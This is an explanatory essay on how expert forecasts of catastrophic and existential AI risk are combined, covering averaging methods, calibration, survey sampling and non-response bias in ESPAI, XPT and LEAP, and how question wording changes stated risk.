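# Combining expert judgments about the risks and timing of advanced AI

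## What it means to combine probability judgments

Combining probability judgments means turning several people's answers to one question into a single answer. Forecasters and regulators do this when they have no series of past cases from which to compute a frequency. This is true of the risk from advanced AI, because nobody can count how often machines as capable as people have caused a catastrophe. People can only offer opinions, stated as a probability ("a 5% chance of extinction") or a date. One way to combine opinions is to let people influence each other. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see feedback on the group's answers and revise over several rounds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI from 2014 to 2024. The other way is to do arithmetic on the separate answers, which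 is how the best-known figures for AI risk are produced. The result is a headline estimate, the single figure people use to report a survey.

*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in May and June 2026, experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave a median probability of 2% for an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050. A few months earlier, leaders in AI safety had given a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The two groups were answering questions about different outcomes and time periods, so the gap between their figures doesn't mean they disagree twelvefold about how dangerous AI is.

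LEAP defined a catastrophe as AI causing the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The safety leaders' question had no death toll, named no cause and ran fifty years longer. It would therefore count a permanent loss of control in which nobody dies, or a natural plague that ended humanity, and LEAP's would count neither. The later date accounts for part of the gap, since LEAP's experts gave 2% for 2050 and 5% for 2100. The severity of the event matters far more. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, summarizes the same month's round of questions, in which the median expert gave 62% to an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050.

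The panels differ too. Most people who attend a meeting of AI safety leaders have already decided that the danger is worth devoting their careers to. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the choice of people can matter. It put a slightly reworded extinction question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers to the audience of an event at Harvard. The audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. Some of that gap probably comes from the rewording, from having the audience tick ranges instead of writing a number, and from the two years between the survey and the event, but these differences are unlikely to explain all of it.

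A group's combined estimate also depends on which average is used. That does not explain the gap between 2% and 25%, since both are medians, but the mean of the same safety leaders' answers was 34%. The AI researchers' 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, gave individual answers of 10%, 10%, 12% and 40% for the chance of a third world war. It combined them using the geometric mean, the fourth root of the four numbers multiplied together, which gave 15%. The median of the same answers is 11% and the arithmetic mean is 18%.

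### Probability, odds and log odds

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, or p/(1−p) for a probability p. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)). They are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. The probability corresponding to log odds L is 1/(1 + e^(−L)).

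| Probability | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −9.21 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |

Log odds are useful because evidence adds up on this scale. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of a disease that 0.1% of people have, and a test that is ten times more likely to come up positive in someone who has it than in someone who does not. Under Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, a positive test multiplies the odds of having the disease by ten. Odds of 1 to 999 become 10 to 999, a probability of about 1%. If we extend the example with a second positive test, equally strong and independent of the first, the odds rise to 100 to 999, or about 9%. A third such test raises them to 1,000 to 999, just over 50%. The three tests raise the probability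 by roughly 1, 8 and 41 percentage points, but each is the same amount of evidence and adds the same 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten, to the log odds.

Log odds change how far apart the figures in the table are. The steps from 0.01% to 1% and from 1% to 50% are both 4.6 in log odds. Two people who say 0.01% and 1% are less than one percentage point apart, but if they started from the same probability, they disagree about the evidence as much as two people who say 1% and 50%. Much of the argument over averaging methods is about whether an average should treat those two gaps as equal. Log odds also help compare the two figures from 2026. LEAP's 2% is −3.9 in log odds, its 5% for the longer horizon is −2.9, and the safety leaders' 25% is −1.1, so matching the dates closes about a third of the gap. The rest comes from who answered and what else was in the question, but these effects can't be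 separated using the two surveys alone.

Adding up evidence in this way is correct only when the pieces are independent. Neyman points out that if one test tends to give a false positive whenever another does, a patient who counts both at full strength will be too confident. A similar problem arises with experts who have read the same papers.

The worked examples that follow treat the five probabilities in the table as answers from a hypothetical panel of five people, each asked whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Their answers are 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, few enough that a reader can redo every calculation by hand. Real panels have disagreed at least as widely.

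### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of 80 events and 8 of them happen, the forecaster is calibrated at that level, since 8/80 is 10%. If 24 had happened, the rate would have been 30% and the forecasts far too low.

Calibration is easy to achieve on its own. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be calibrated but useless. The prompt that *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) used to turn language models into forecasters therefore also includes resolution, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

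The Brier score rewards both calibration and resolution. For a single question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An answer of 10% scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does. The score for many questions is the average. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If 20 events happen across 100 questions, a forecaster who says 20% every time scores 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. Suppose another forecaster says 60% on 20 of the questions, where 12 events happen, and 10% on the other 80, where 8 happen. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but the second scores 0.12, entirely because of better resolution.

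The choice between a median and a mean can matter more for one group of forecasters than for another. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, gives results for human groups on ForecastBench, a standard set of forecasting questions on which lower scores are better. The median answer of superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, scored 0.111, and the median answer of the general public scored 0.145. Replacing the median with the mean on each question hardly changed the superforecasters' score (0.112) but worsened the public's to 0.159. A likely reason is that the public survey contained more extreme answers, which shift a mean much more than a median.

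The Brier score barely distinguishes between the very small probabilities common in answers about extinction. If the true chance of some event is 1%, a person who says 0.01% does worse than a person who says 1% by only about 0.0001 per question on average, a difference too small to detect in any tournament. Yet someone who planned around the lower figure would underestimate the risk by a factor of 100. Forecasts of extinction also can't be scored if extinction happens, because no one would be left to score them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could score participants in a 2022 tournament on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, but it could not score the long-range forecasts that the organizers had convened them to make.

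### What the number is for

No average is best for every purpose. People combine probability judgments for at least three reasons: to describe what a group believes, to estimate the event's probability as well as possible, and to guide a decision.

The simplest of these purposes is to describe what a group believes. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) complain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that public debate about AI "rarely culminate[s] in precise, falsifiable forecasts", and they use their panel to collect such forecasts from people in industry, academia and policy. For this purpose, each member of the group should count equally, and the median is a sensible summary if reported with some measure of the spread. Any adjustment meant to make the figure more accurate as a forecast would attribute to the group a view it does not hold.

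Someone who wants the best probability of the event can legitimately give good forecasters more weight or drop an answer that rests on a misreading. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, also publishes forecasts from four leading language models. In September 2026 their median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, with individual answers from 1.5% to 7.5%. Almost everyone who consults that figure wants to know about the risk of catastrophe rather than the models' opinions. The best estimate can even lie outside the range of the answers. In the disease example, suppose that two doctors have each seen a different positive test and each gives a probability of 1%. Every ordinary average of their answers is 1%, but if the tests are independent, the right probability is about 9%. If both doctors saw the same test, it is still 1%. Forecasters call the correction for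 independent evidence extremizing, and whether it suits AI risk depends on how much evidence the respondents share.

When an aggregate informs a decision, the consequences of error also matter. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on a study from MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative in which 272 experts considered 24 categories of AI risk. They judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. The study defined catastrophe as over a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy, a much lower bar than LEAP's. An official whose rules require action above 10% needs to know whether an aggregate is 9% or 11%, but not whether it is 15% or 30%. The second difference matters far more to an official who sets a budget in proportion to the expected loss.

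To guide a decision, a single person who trusts the number and has to choose today seems to need only the best probability, which they can multiply by the stakes. A single figure works less well when waiting is possible. Compare a panel whose members all say 10% with a panel split evenly between 1% and 19%. The plain average is 10% in both cases, which hides the fact that somebody in the divided panel is badly wrong. It would be worth paying for a study that could find out who before committing the money elsewhere. A single figure also works less well for a public body that must justify its choice to people on both sides of the split.

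In practice, people confuse these aims, usually by quoting a description of expert opinion as if it were an estimate of the risk. The median AI researcher's answer of 5% in 2023 is a fact about AI researchers. Treating 5% as the risk requires further assumptions, such as that the researchers understood the question the same way and that their errors roughly cancel, which a survey does not establish.

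### The main surveys and the order of the work

Most of the expert answers discussed here come from three projects. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by the research group AI Impacts, surveys people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the October 2023 round, with 2,778 respondents, as a rerun of surveys from 2016 and 2022 with nearly identical questions, which makes the rounds comparable. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). According to Rose Hadshar and the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of deliberation from June to October 2022, with rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. LEAP, from the same institute, has put new questions to experts, superforecasters and members of the public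 since 2025. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth round, which closed in July 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that surveying the same people repeatedly may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise. This is an advantage over one-off surveys, but it doesn't correct for any bias in who agreed to take part.

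Turning such answers into a headline estimate, or checking how someone else did it, involves a series of decisions. Their order matters because no averaging method can fix a badly chosen panel or a question that respondents interpreted differently.

1. Whose answers to use, and how far those people disagree.
2. What the question asked, and whether its wording or answer format pushed the answers up or down.
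3. For questions about when something will happen, how to turn each person's dates into a curve and merge the curves.
4. Which average to take: the median, the mean (also called the linear pool), or the geometric mean of odds, which averages the log odds and converts the result back to a probability.
5. How to combine answers to conditional questions. LEAP's median expert, for example, gave an AI catastrophe by 2050 a 1% chance if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.
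6. Whether the respondents hold enough separate evidence to justify moving the aggregate further from a baseline than their average lies.
7. How large that adjustment should be.
8. Whether to ask respondents to predict one another's answers as well, which can help to show what they all know already.
9. How much extra weight, if any, a good forecasting record earns.

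## Who was asked, and how far they disagree

In January 2024, news headlines reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure was the median answer in the 2023 round of ESPAI, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the survey may have been biased toward alarm. To judge an objection like this, a reader needs to know, besides the median, which population the organizers wanted to describe, how they chose whom to invite, how many replied, and how the individual answers are distributed.

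Newer surveys of AI researchers are less useful for estimating the risk. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on one in which more than half of the respondents favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A policy preference doesn't reveal a probability estimate, since a person might want a slowdown because of a 1% risk of extinction or a near-certain loss of jobs. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers about their attitudes to various issues. ESPAI had another round in 2024, but *FAQ*, a defense of the survey's methods by its lead researcher, Grace, described the results as "coming soon".

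### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The 2023 ESPAI set out to survey everyone who had published the year before at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the sampling in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in October 2025. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the addresses didn't work. Of the 18,459 people they could reach, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

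To keep the survey short, the organizers gave most questions to a random subset of respondents, so the extinction question with a mean of 16.2% has only 1,321 answers. Random assignment adds some noise but no bias. Few people quit or skipped questions, which limits the bias that could arise if those who found the extinction questions absurd dropped out. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. In the worst case Grace considers, everyone who quit or skipped was among the least concerned. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

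Nearly every respondent answered a related question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They had to assume that HLMI will exist and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. About 42% of respondents gave it less than 5%, about 20% gave it at least 5% but less than 10%, and 38% gave it 10% or more.

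That distribution is more informative than the median. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 10%, and the mean was 14%. Both figures fell substantially in 2023, but the median stayed at 5%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% while opinion changes a lot, then jump to 10% after a small further change. Something like this happened when the wording of the extinction question changed. The share of respondents giving at least 10% was 47% on one version and 51% on the other, but the median doubled from 5% to 10%.

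### The 85% who did not reply

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who don't reply would have answered differently from those who do. For a mean, it is

bias = (1 − r) × (m_R − m_N),

where r is the response rate, m_R is the mean among respondents and m_N is the mean that non-respondents would have given. Suppose that ESPAI's non-respondents would have averaged 7% for the worst outcome instead of 9%. The mean for everyone the organizers reached would be 0.15 × 9% + 0.85 × 7% = 7.3%, so the published mean would be 1.7 percentage points too high. If the two groups would have given the same mean, there is no bias at any response rate.

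A response rate of 15% is fairly ordinary for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. Grace also contrasts ESPAI's 15% with the 4% for the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. The higher rate alone reduces non-response bias only slightly, because the bias is the difference between respondents and non-respondents multiplied by the share who did not respond, which was 0.85 for ESPAI and 0.96 for the other survey. The organizers' efforts to make the two groups similar matter more. Grace, who was judging a rival survey, found no sign that O'Donovan and colleagues had tried to reduce or measure non-response bias.

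The distribution of ESPAI's answers shows how much non-respondents would have to differ from respondents to change the median. The median for everyone the organizers reached would fall below 5% if more than about 51% of non-respondents gave the worst outcome less than a 5% chance, compared with 42% of respondents. It would rise to 10% if about 52% of non-respondents gave that outcome at least a 10% chance, compared with 38% of respondents. Neither difference is large enough to dismiss without evidence.

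The organizers tried to attract people regardless of their opinions. They tested a $50 payment on a small group, found that it raised the response rate substantially, and then offered it to everyone. They also sent at least four reminders. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", although recipients could have found out more because it linked to earlier rounds and named some of the researchers.

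The survey team also looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

These imbalances distort the result only if the groups also hold different views. Respondents in industry and academia both gave a median of 5% for extinction. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave the worst outcome a chance of 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. Women expected fewer extreme outcomes of either kind, but they made up only about a tenth of each sample. People who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10% for extinction, twice the median of those who had studied in Europe or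 North America. A sample with more people who had studied in Asia would probably show slightly more concern.

Comparing public records can't reveal differences in opinion between people who otherwise look alike. The most useful evidence on such differences comes from a question about how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the highest answer, that the topic was a particular interest of theirs. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as in the full sample. People who have thought so little about a subject are unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey because of it, so worried volunteers probably don't explain the 5%.

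This makes the figure more credible as a description of AI researchers' views but less credible as an estimate of the risk. Many respondents were estimating the probability of something they had discussed a few times at most. Five percent may be what people say when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", a problem related to how the question was worded.

Leaving out the worried respondents also doesn't account for people who ignored the invitation because they find the whole subject silly. Grace knows of a few such people and mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that they might make up 10% of non-respondents, though Grace thinks that figure is too high. If it is right, if all of these people would have given the worst outcome a probability of zero, and if the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, then about 48% of non-respondents would have answered below 5%. Lowering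 the median would take 51%, so it would stay the same, and the mean would drop only from 9% to about 8.2%.

A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues is harder to reconcile with ESPAI. It sampled authors from two of the same conferences and offered the same kinds of outcome, from extremely good to extremely bad. Grace and colleagues report that 524 of the 2,652 people invited took part, and that their median probability for the extremely bad outcome was 2%. ESPAI's median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Because answers cluster at round numbers, a modest difference in who replied could explain the gap, but so could something else about the survey. The 5% figure is probably less stable than three identical medians suggest.

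### Panels chosen by hand

The organizers of smaller panels usually pick people for what they know or for how well they forecast, so a response rate says less about whom the panel represents. The XPT brought together superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and existential risk in general. The group sizes that Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute gave, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, appear to be the wrong way round. Grace and colleagues count 88 superforecasters who answered the question about extinction from AI, so the totals were probably 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The medians for extinction from AI by 2100 were:

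| XPT group | Median | 95% confidence interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1% to 4.03% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

The intervals come from bootstrapping. An analyst randomly draws a new panel of the same size from the actual answers, allowing repeats, and records its median. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of those medians form the interval. The AI experts' interval is wide because there were few of them; the AI, nuclear and biological experts together numbered only 59. A different group of similar AI experts could easily have produced a median of 1% or 8%. There were only 15 general existential risk experts, but their whole interval lies above the superforecasters' interval, so the twelvefold gap between the two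 medians is unlikely to be due to chance.

A single median for the whole tournament would depend heavily on how many people of each type the organizers recruited. Adding 50 superforecasters would pull it down, and adding 50 specialists in existential risk would push it up, even if nobody learned anything about AI. It is better to report the groups separately and then decide openly how much weight each deserves, partly on the basis of their forecasting records. The participants had also spent months discussing their forecasts together, so their final answers were not independent.

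LEAP's experts include people from industry and policy, so they are a broader group than ESPAI's, who all publish technical research. Both groups' medians are 5%, but LEAP's is for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, even one from which civilization later recovers, while ESPAI's is for an extremely bad outcome.

The narrowest of these panels produced the 25% figure from AI safety leaders. Its 59 respondents answered in February 2026 in connection with a meeting about existential risk. In the comments on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, readers disputed whether the results represented "leaders and key thinkers" in AI safety generally. One pointed out that several groups concerned about existential risk lie outside the circle around effective altruism and its offices, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to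 AI development. Both are more pessimistic than most of the field, so including more of their members would probably have raised the median. Someone who had helped run the survey replied that the areas of broad agreement roughly reflected the data, and that the leaders held a wide range of views.

### People drawn to a field by their beliefs

People who work on AI safety may give high estimates of the danger because years of study convinced them, or because they were already worried when they chose the work. The same ambiguity appears in ESPAI, where respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the issue gave a median 9% chance of extinction, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues note that thinking about a topic presumably improves predictions, but that concern may also lead people to think about it.

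Picking the more worried half of ordinary AI researchers, regardless of what they knew, would give a mean extinction estimate almost as high as the safety leaders' 34%. The 1,321 AI researchers had a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The less worried half gave answers between 0% and 5%, so their mean must lie in that range. For the overall mean to be 16.2%, the more worried half must have averaged between 27% and 32%. The safety leaders may still know something that other researchers don't, but their high mean is weak evidence of it.

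The objection also applies to people who build AI. Students who expect the technology to end in disaster have a reason to choose another career, and researchers who come to that view have a reason to leave. ESPAI's results are consistent with this. The share of respondents giving at least a 5% chance to the extremely bad outcome was 54% among those with five or more years in their current field, 51% among those with ten or more, and 48% among those with twenty or more. But experience might also have taught the longer-serving respondents that predictions about AI tend to be overblown, or they might have formed their views when few researchers discussed extinction. There may also be no strong effect, since the share among respondents with more than 10,000 citations was 56%, close to the overall figure.

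A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations. Researchers would have to ask people for their estimates before they choose a specialty and again some years later. If future safety researchers already gave 25% as students, selection explains most of the gap. If they started near 5% and moved up as they learned more, their current answers deserve more weight. Until someone collects such data, it seems wrong either to treat the safety leaders as the people who know best or to dismiss their answers as those of activists, and AI developers' reassurance calls for the same caution.

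### Separating uncertainty from disagreement

A panel's forecasts can be spread out because each member is unsure, because the members disagree, or both. When members give a range instead of a single number, an analyst can measure the uncertainty and the disagreement separately. Suppose three people forecast what percentage of a certain kind of office work AI will do in 2030.

1. Fit a probability distribution to each person's answers, and note its mean and standard deviation (a measure of how wide it is). Say that the means are 10, 20 and 30, and the standard deviations are 6, 8 and 10.
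2. Square the standard deviations to get the variances, which are 36, 64 and 100. Their average, 66.7, is the uncertainty within people.
3. Find how far each person's mean is from the overall mean of 20, and square the distances to get 100, 0 and 100. Their average, also 66.7, is the disagreement between people.
4. Add the two. The total, 133.3, is the variance of the distribution that results from averaging the three people's distributions.

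In symbols, with mᵢ and sᵢ for person i's mean and standard deviation and m̄ for the average of the means,

total variance = average of sᵢ² + average of (mᵢ − m̄)².

In the example, half of the variance is uncertainty within people and half is disagreement between them, which is roughly what the Forecasting Research Institute found for LEAP's experts. If nearly all of it had been uncertainty within people, the experts would have given similar forecasts, and it would hardly matter whom the institute had asked or which average it used. Each expert would have been confident if nearly all of it had been disagreement, and most of them would have had to be wrong. With an even split, an aggregator discards half of the variance by keeping only each person's central answer, or by treating a typical expert's range as the uncertainty of the whole panel. The typical standard deviation within a person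 in the example is about 8 points, and the standard deviation of the combined forecast is 11.5, about 40% larger.

The split depends on people reporting their uncertainty accurately. Overconfident respondents give ranges that are too narrow, which makes disagreement look like a larger share of the total than it is. Respondents who interpret a question differently also add to the measured disagreement, even if they agree about the facts.

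For a yes-or-no event such as extinction, the calculation is less informative. A person who states a probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), however much or little they have studied the question. For the hypothetical panel of five with answers of 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, the total variance is 0.115, of which 0.035, or 31%, is disagreement. Almost all of that disagreement comes from the 50% answer. Without it, the share falls to 4%, although the remaining answers still differ by a factor of 1,000, because differences between small probabilities add little to the variance even when they are large in log odds.

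ESPAI's respondents were often unsure as individuals too, so they did not form two opposing camps. Of those who thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to the extremely bad outcome. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to the extremely good one.

A confidence interval around a mean, unlike either kind of spread, estimates how much the mean would vary if the organizers drew another sample of the same size from the same kind of respondents. Its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers. ESPAI received 461 usable answers about when HLMI would arrive in 2022 and 1,714 in 2023, so the interval should shrink by about half even if nobody's opinion had changed. Grace and colleagues warn that the narrower interval in 2023 reflects the larger sample, "not respondents’ predictions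 converging".

The extinction question shows that such an interval can be narrow even when people disagree widely. The 1,321 answers had a mean of 16.2%. Their spread is limited because probabilities must lie between 0% and 100%, so the usual 95% interval for the mean can't be wider than about 14% to 18%. Yet at least half of the respondents gave 5% or less, well below the whole interval. A million answers from the same kind of people would have narrowed the interval to a small fraction of a percentage point, but the respondents would have disagreed just as much, and any bias in who replied would have remained.

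## How wording and answer format change the stated risk

Even a perfectly representative panel can give very different figures for what sounds like a single risk. Some differences are real because the questions describe different events. Others are framing effects, where the wording or answer format changes the answers even though the event is the same or nearly the same.

Logic provides a partial test for the effects of wording and format. If every case of event B is also a case of event A, no consistent person can think B more likely than A. If a group rates B higher, the wording or format probably caused it. If the group rates A higher, the gap may be genuine, although the wording could still have made it larger or smaller.

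### Questions about different events

In the same weeks of 2026, LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 2% chance of one that kills a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The gap comes almost entirely from the size of the event. Many airliner crashes kill more than 50 people. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that respondents most often expected the smaller event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

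Which group looks more worried also depends on the event. Superforecasters put the probability of the smaller event at 70%, higher than the experts did, while the public put it at 35%. Yet in the XPT, superforecasters considered extinction from AI about an eighth as likely as the AI experts did. The two results come from different panels in different years, but they are compatible, because a person can expect AI to cause serious accidents and still doubt that any of them will end humanity.

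No standard ratio converts an estimate of catastrophe risk into an estimate of extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which summarizes the XPT, reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, from any cause, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The experts thus considered extinction about a third as likely as catastrophe, while the superforecasters considered it about a ninth as likely.

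Changing the event being forecast can make a disagreement almost disappear. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director described a later project with 22 participants. The skeptics gave a 0.1% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the concerned group gave 25%. When asked about the next 1,000 years and a broader set of bad outcomes, including AI halving the human population and greatly reducing well-being, the skeptics gave 30% and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of the original disagreement was apparently about timing, though some of the convergence may come from the broader set of outcomes.

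*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the Delphi study of 272 experts, used a threshold between LEAP's two. For each risk they knew about, experts spread probability over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period from 2025 to 2030. If nobody takes new measures against AI risks, their mean probability of catastrophic harm was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 12.8% for false information. The XPT's figures for an AI catastrophe by 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%.

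Most of that gap probably comes from how the studies defined a catastrophe. The XPT required about 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study also counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The financial threshold may be the easiest to reach. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, so five more years at that rate would exceed $100 billion without any single disaster. AI accounts for only part of those losses, but an expert who adds up damage over five years will give a much higher estimate than one who imagines a single disaster. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind and that the thresholds may not be equally severe. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be comparable to 100 million deaths rather than one million.

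The Delphi figures are also means, while the XPT's are medians, which probably widens the gap. The estimates depend on assumptions about policy too. When the experts assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, their figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%.

The 18 risks that reached 10% in this study can't be combined into a near-certain catastrophe, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the 18 were independent 10% risks, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the joint probability, and they warn that small changes to the thresholds could move individual risks across the 10% line.

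### Four questions for AI researchers

The 2023 ESPAI asked about outcomes as bad as extinction in four ways. Every respondent was supposed to get the first question below and one of the other three, chosen at random. The last column gives the share of respondents who put the probability at 10% or more.

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
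| An "extremely bad" long-run impact of HLMI, "e.g. human extinction" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Grace and colleagues call the answers to the extinction questions "mostly consistent", which is fair for the medians but not for the means of the first two questions. The mean was 9% for the first question and 16.2% for the second, when the first should be higher. The first question covers any extremely bad outcome, and respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist. The second covers a narrower set of outcomes, and respondents had to allow for the possibility that nobody ever builds HLMI. A consistent respondent should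 therefore give the first question the higher answer, unless they expect a weaker kind of AI to end humanity.

The answer format is a plausible cause. In the first question, respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which made them leave room for good and neutral futures. The second question presented a single terrible outcome. Listing the alternatives may have produced more careful answers, but people also tend to give every option some probability. A Delphi expert who had no idea how much harm to expect and spread probability evenly over the five levels would have given catastrophe 20%, close to the panel's mean for its two highest risks. ESPAI's 9% shows that a five-option question doesn't have to produce an answer near 20%, so it is hard to tell how much this tendency affected the Delphi study.

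The question about losing control also produced answers in the wrong order. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the third question should have a lower median than the second, but its median was twice as high. The shares of respondents giving at least 10% differed by only four percentage points, and random assignment alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. But the 2022 survey, with far fewer answers, had the same pair of medians. The third question's median may be higher because naming a specific mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine.

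The 100-year limit, by contrast, lowered the share from 47% to 41%, as it should. Either most respondents think nearly all the danger falls within a century, or some paid little attention to the limit.

Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, depending on the question. Giving the full range is more careful than giving one figure, since someone could accurately quote only the 51% to sound alarming or only the 38% to sound reassuring.

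The phrase "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" poses another problem because it covers futures in which billions of people are alive. Suppose AI systems run every government and nobody can remove them, but people live long and comfortable lives. Some respondents would call that severe disempowerment and others a success. It is also unclear whether the phrase covers a permanent dictatorship that relies on AI, because the dictator is human and still has power.

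Grace chose the broader wording to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. She acknowledges that the survey can't show how much of the probability is for literal extinction, but she sees some evidence that the share is low. Some respondents wrote in other outcomes, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about problems other than extinction. The 5% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the median researcher's probability of literal extinction.

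### Percentages and "1 in X"

The largest known effect of answer format on estimates of extinction risk comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of 912 college graduates, which accompanied the XPT. Answering in percentages, they gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, respondents from the same sample saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

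The first of those drops is by a factor of 750,000. In log odds it is a change of 13.6, and an equal change in the other direction would raise 5% to 99.998%. No choice of method for averaging the answers to the original question could change the result by anywhere near as much.

The follow-up changed two things at once, so it can't show whether the examples or the format caused the drop. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement expected the examples of rare events to have pulled people toward tiny numbers, while another thought the format would have a similar effect with hardly any examples. An experiment could separate the two effects by asking some people for percentages and others for "1 in X" answers, with and without examples in each case.

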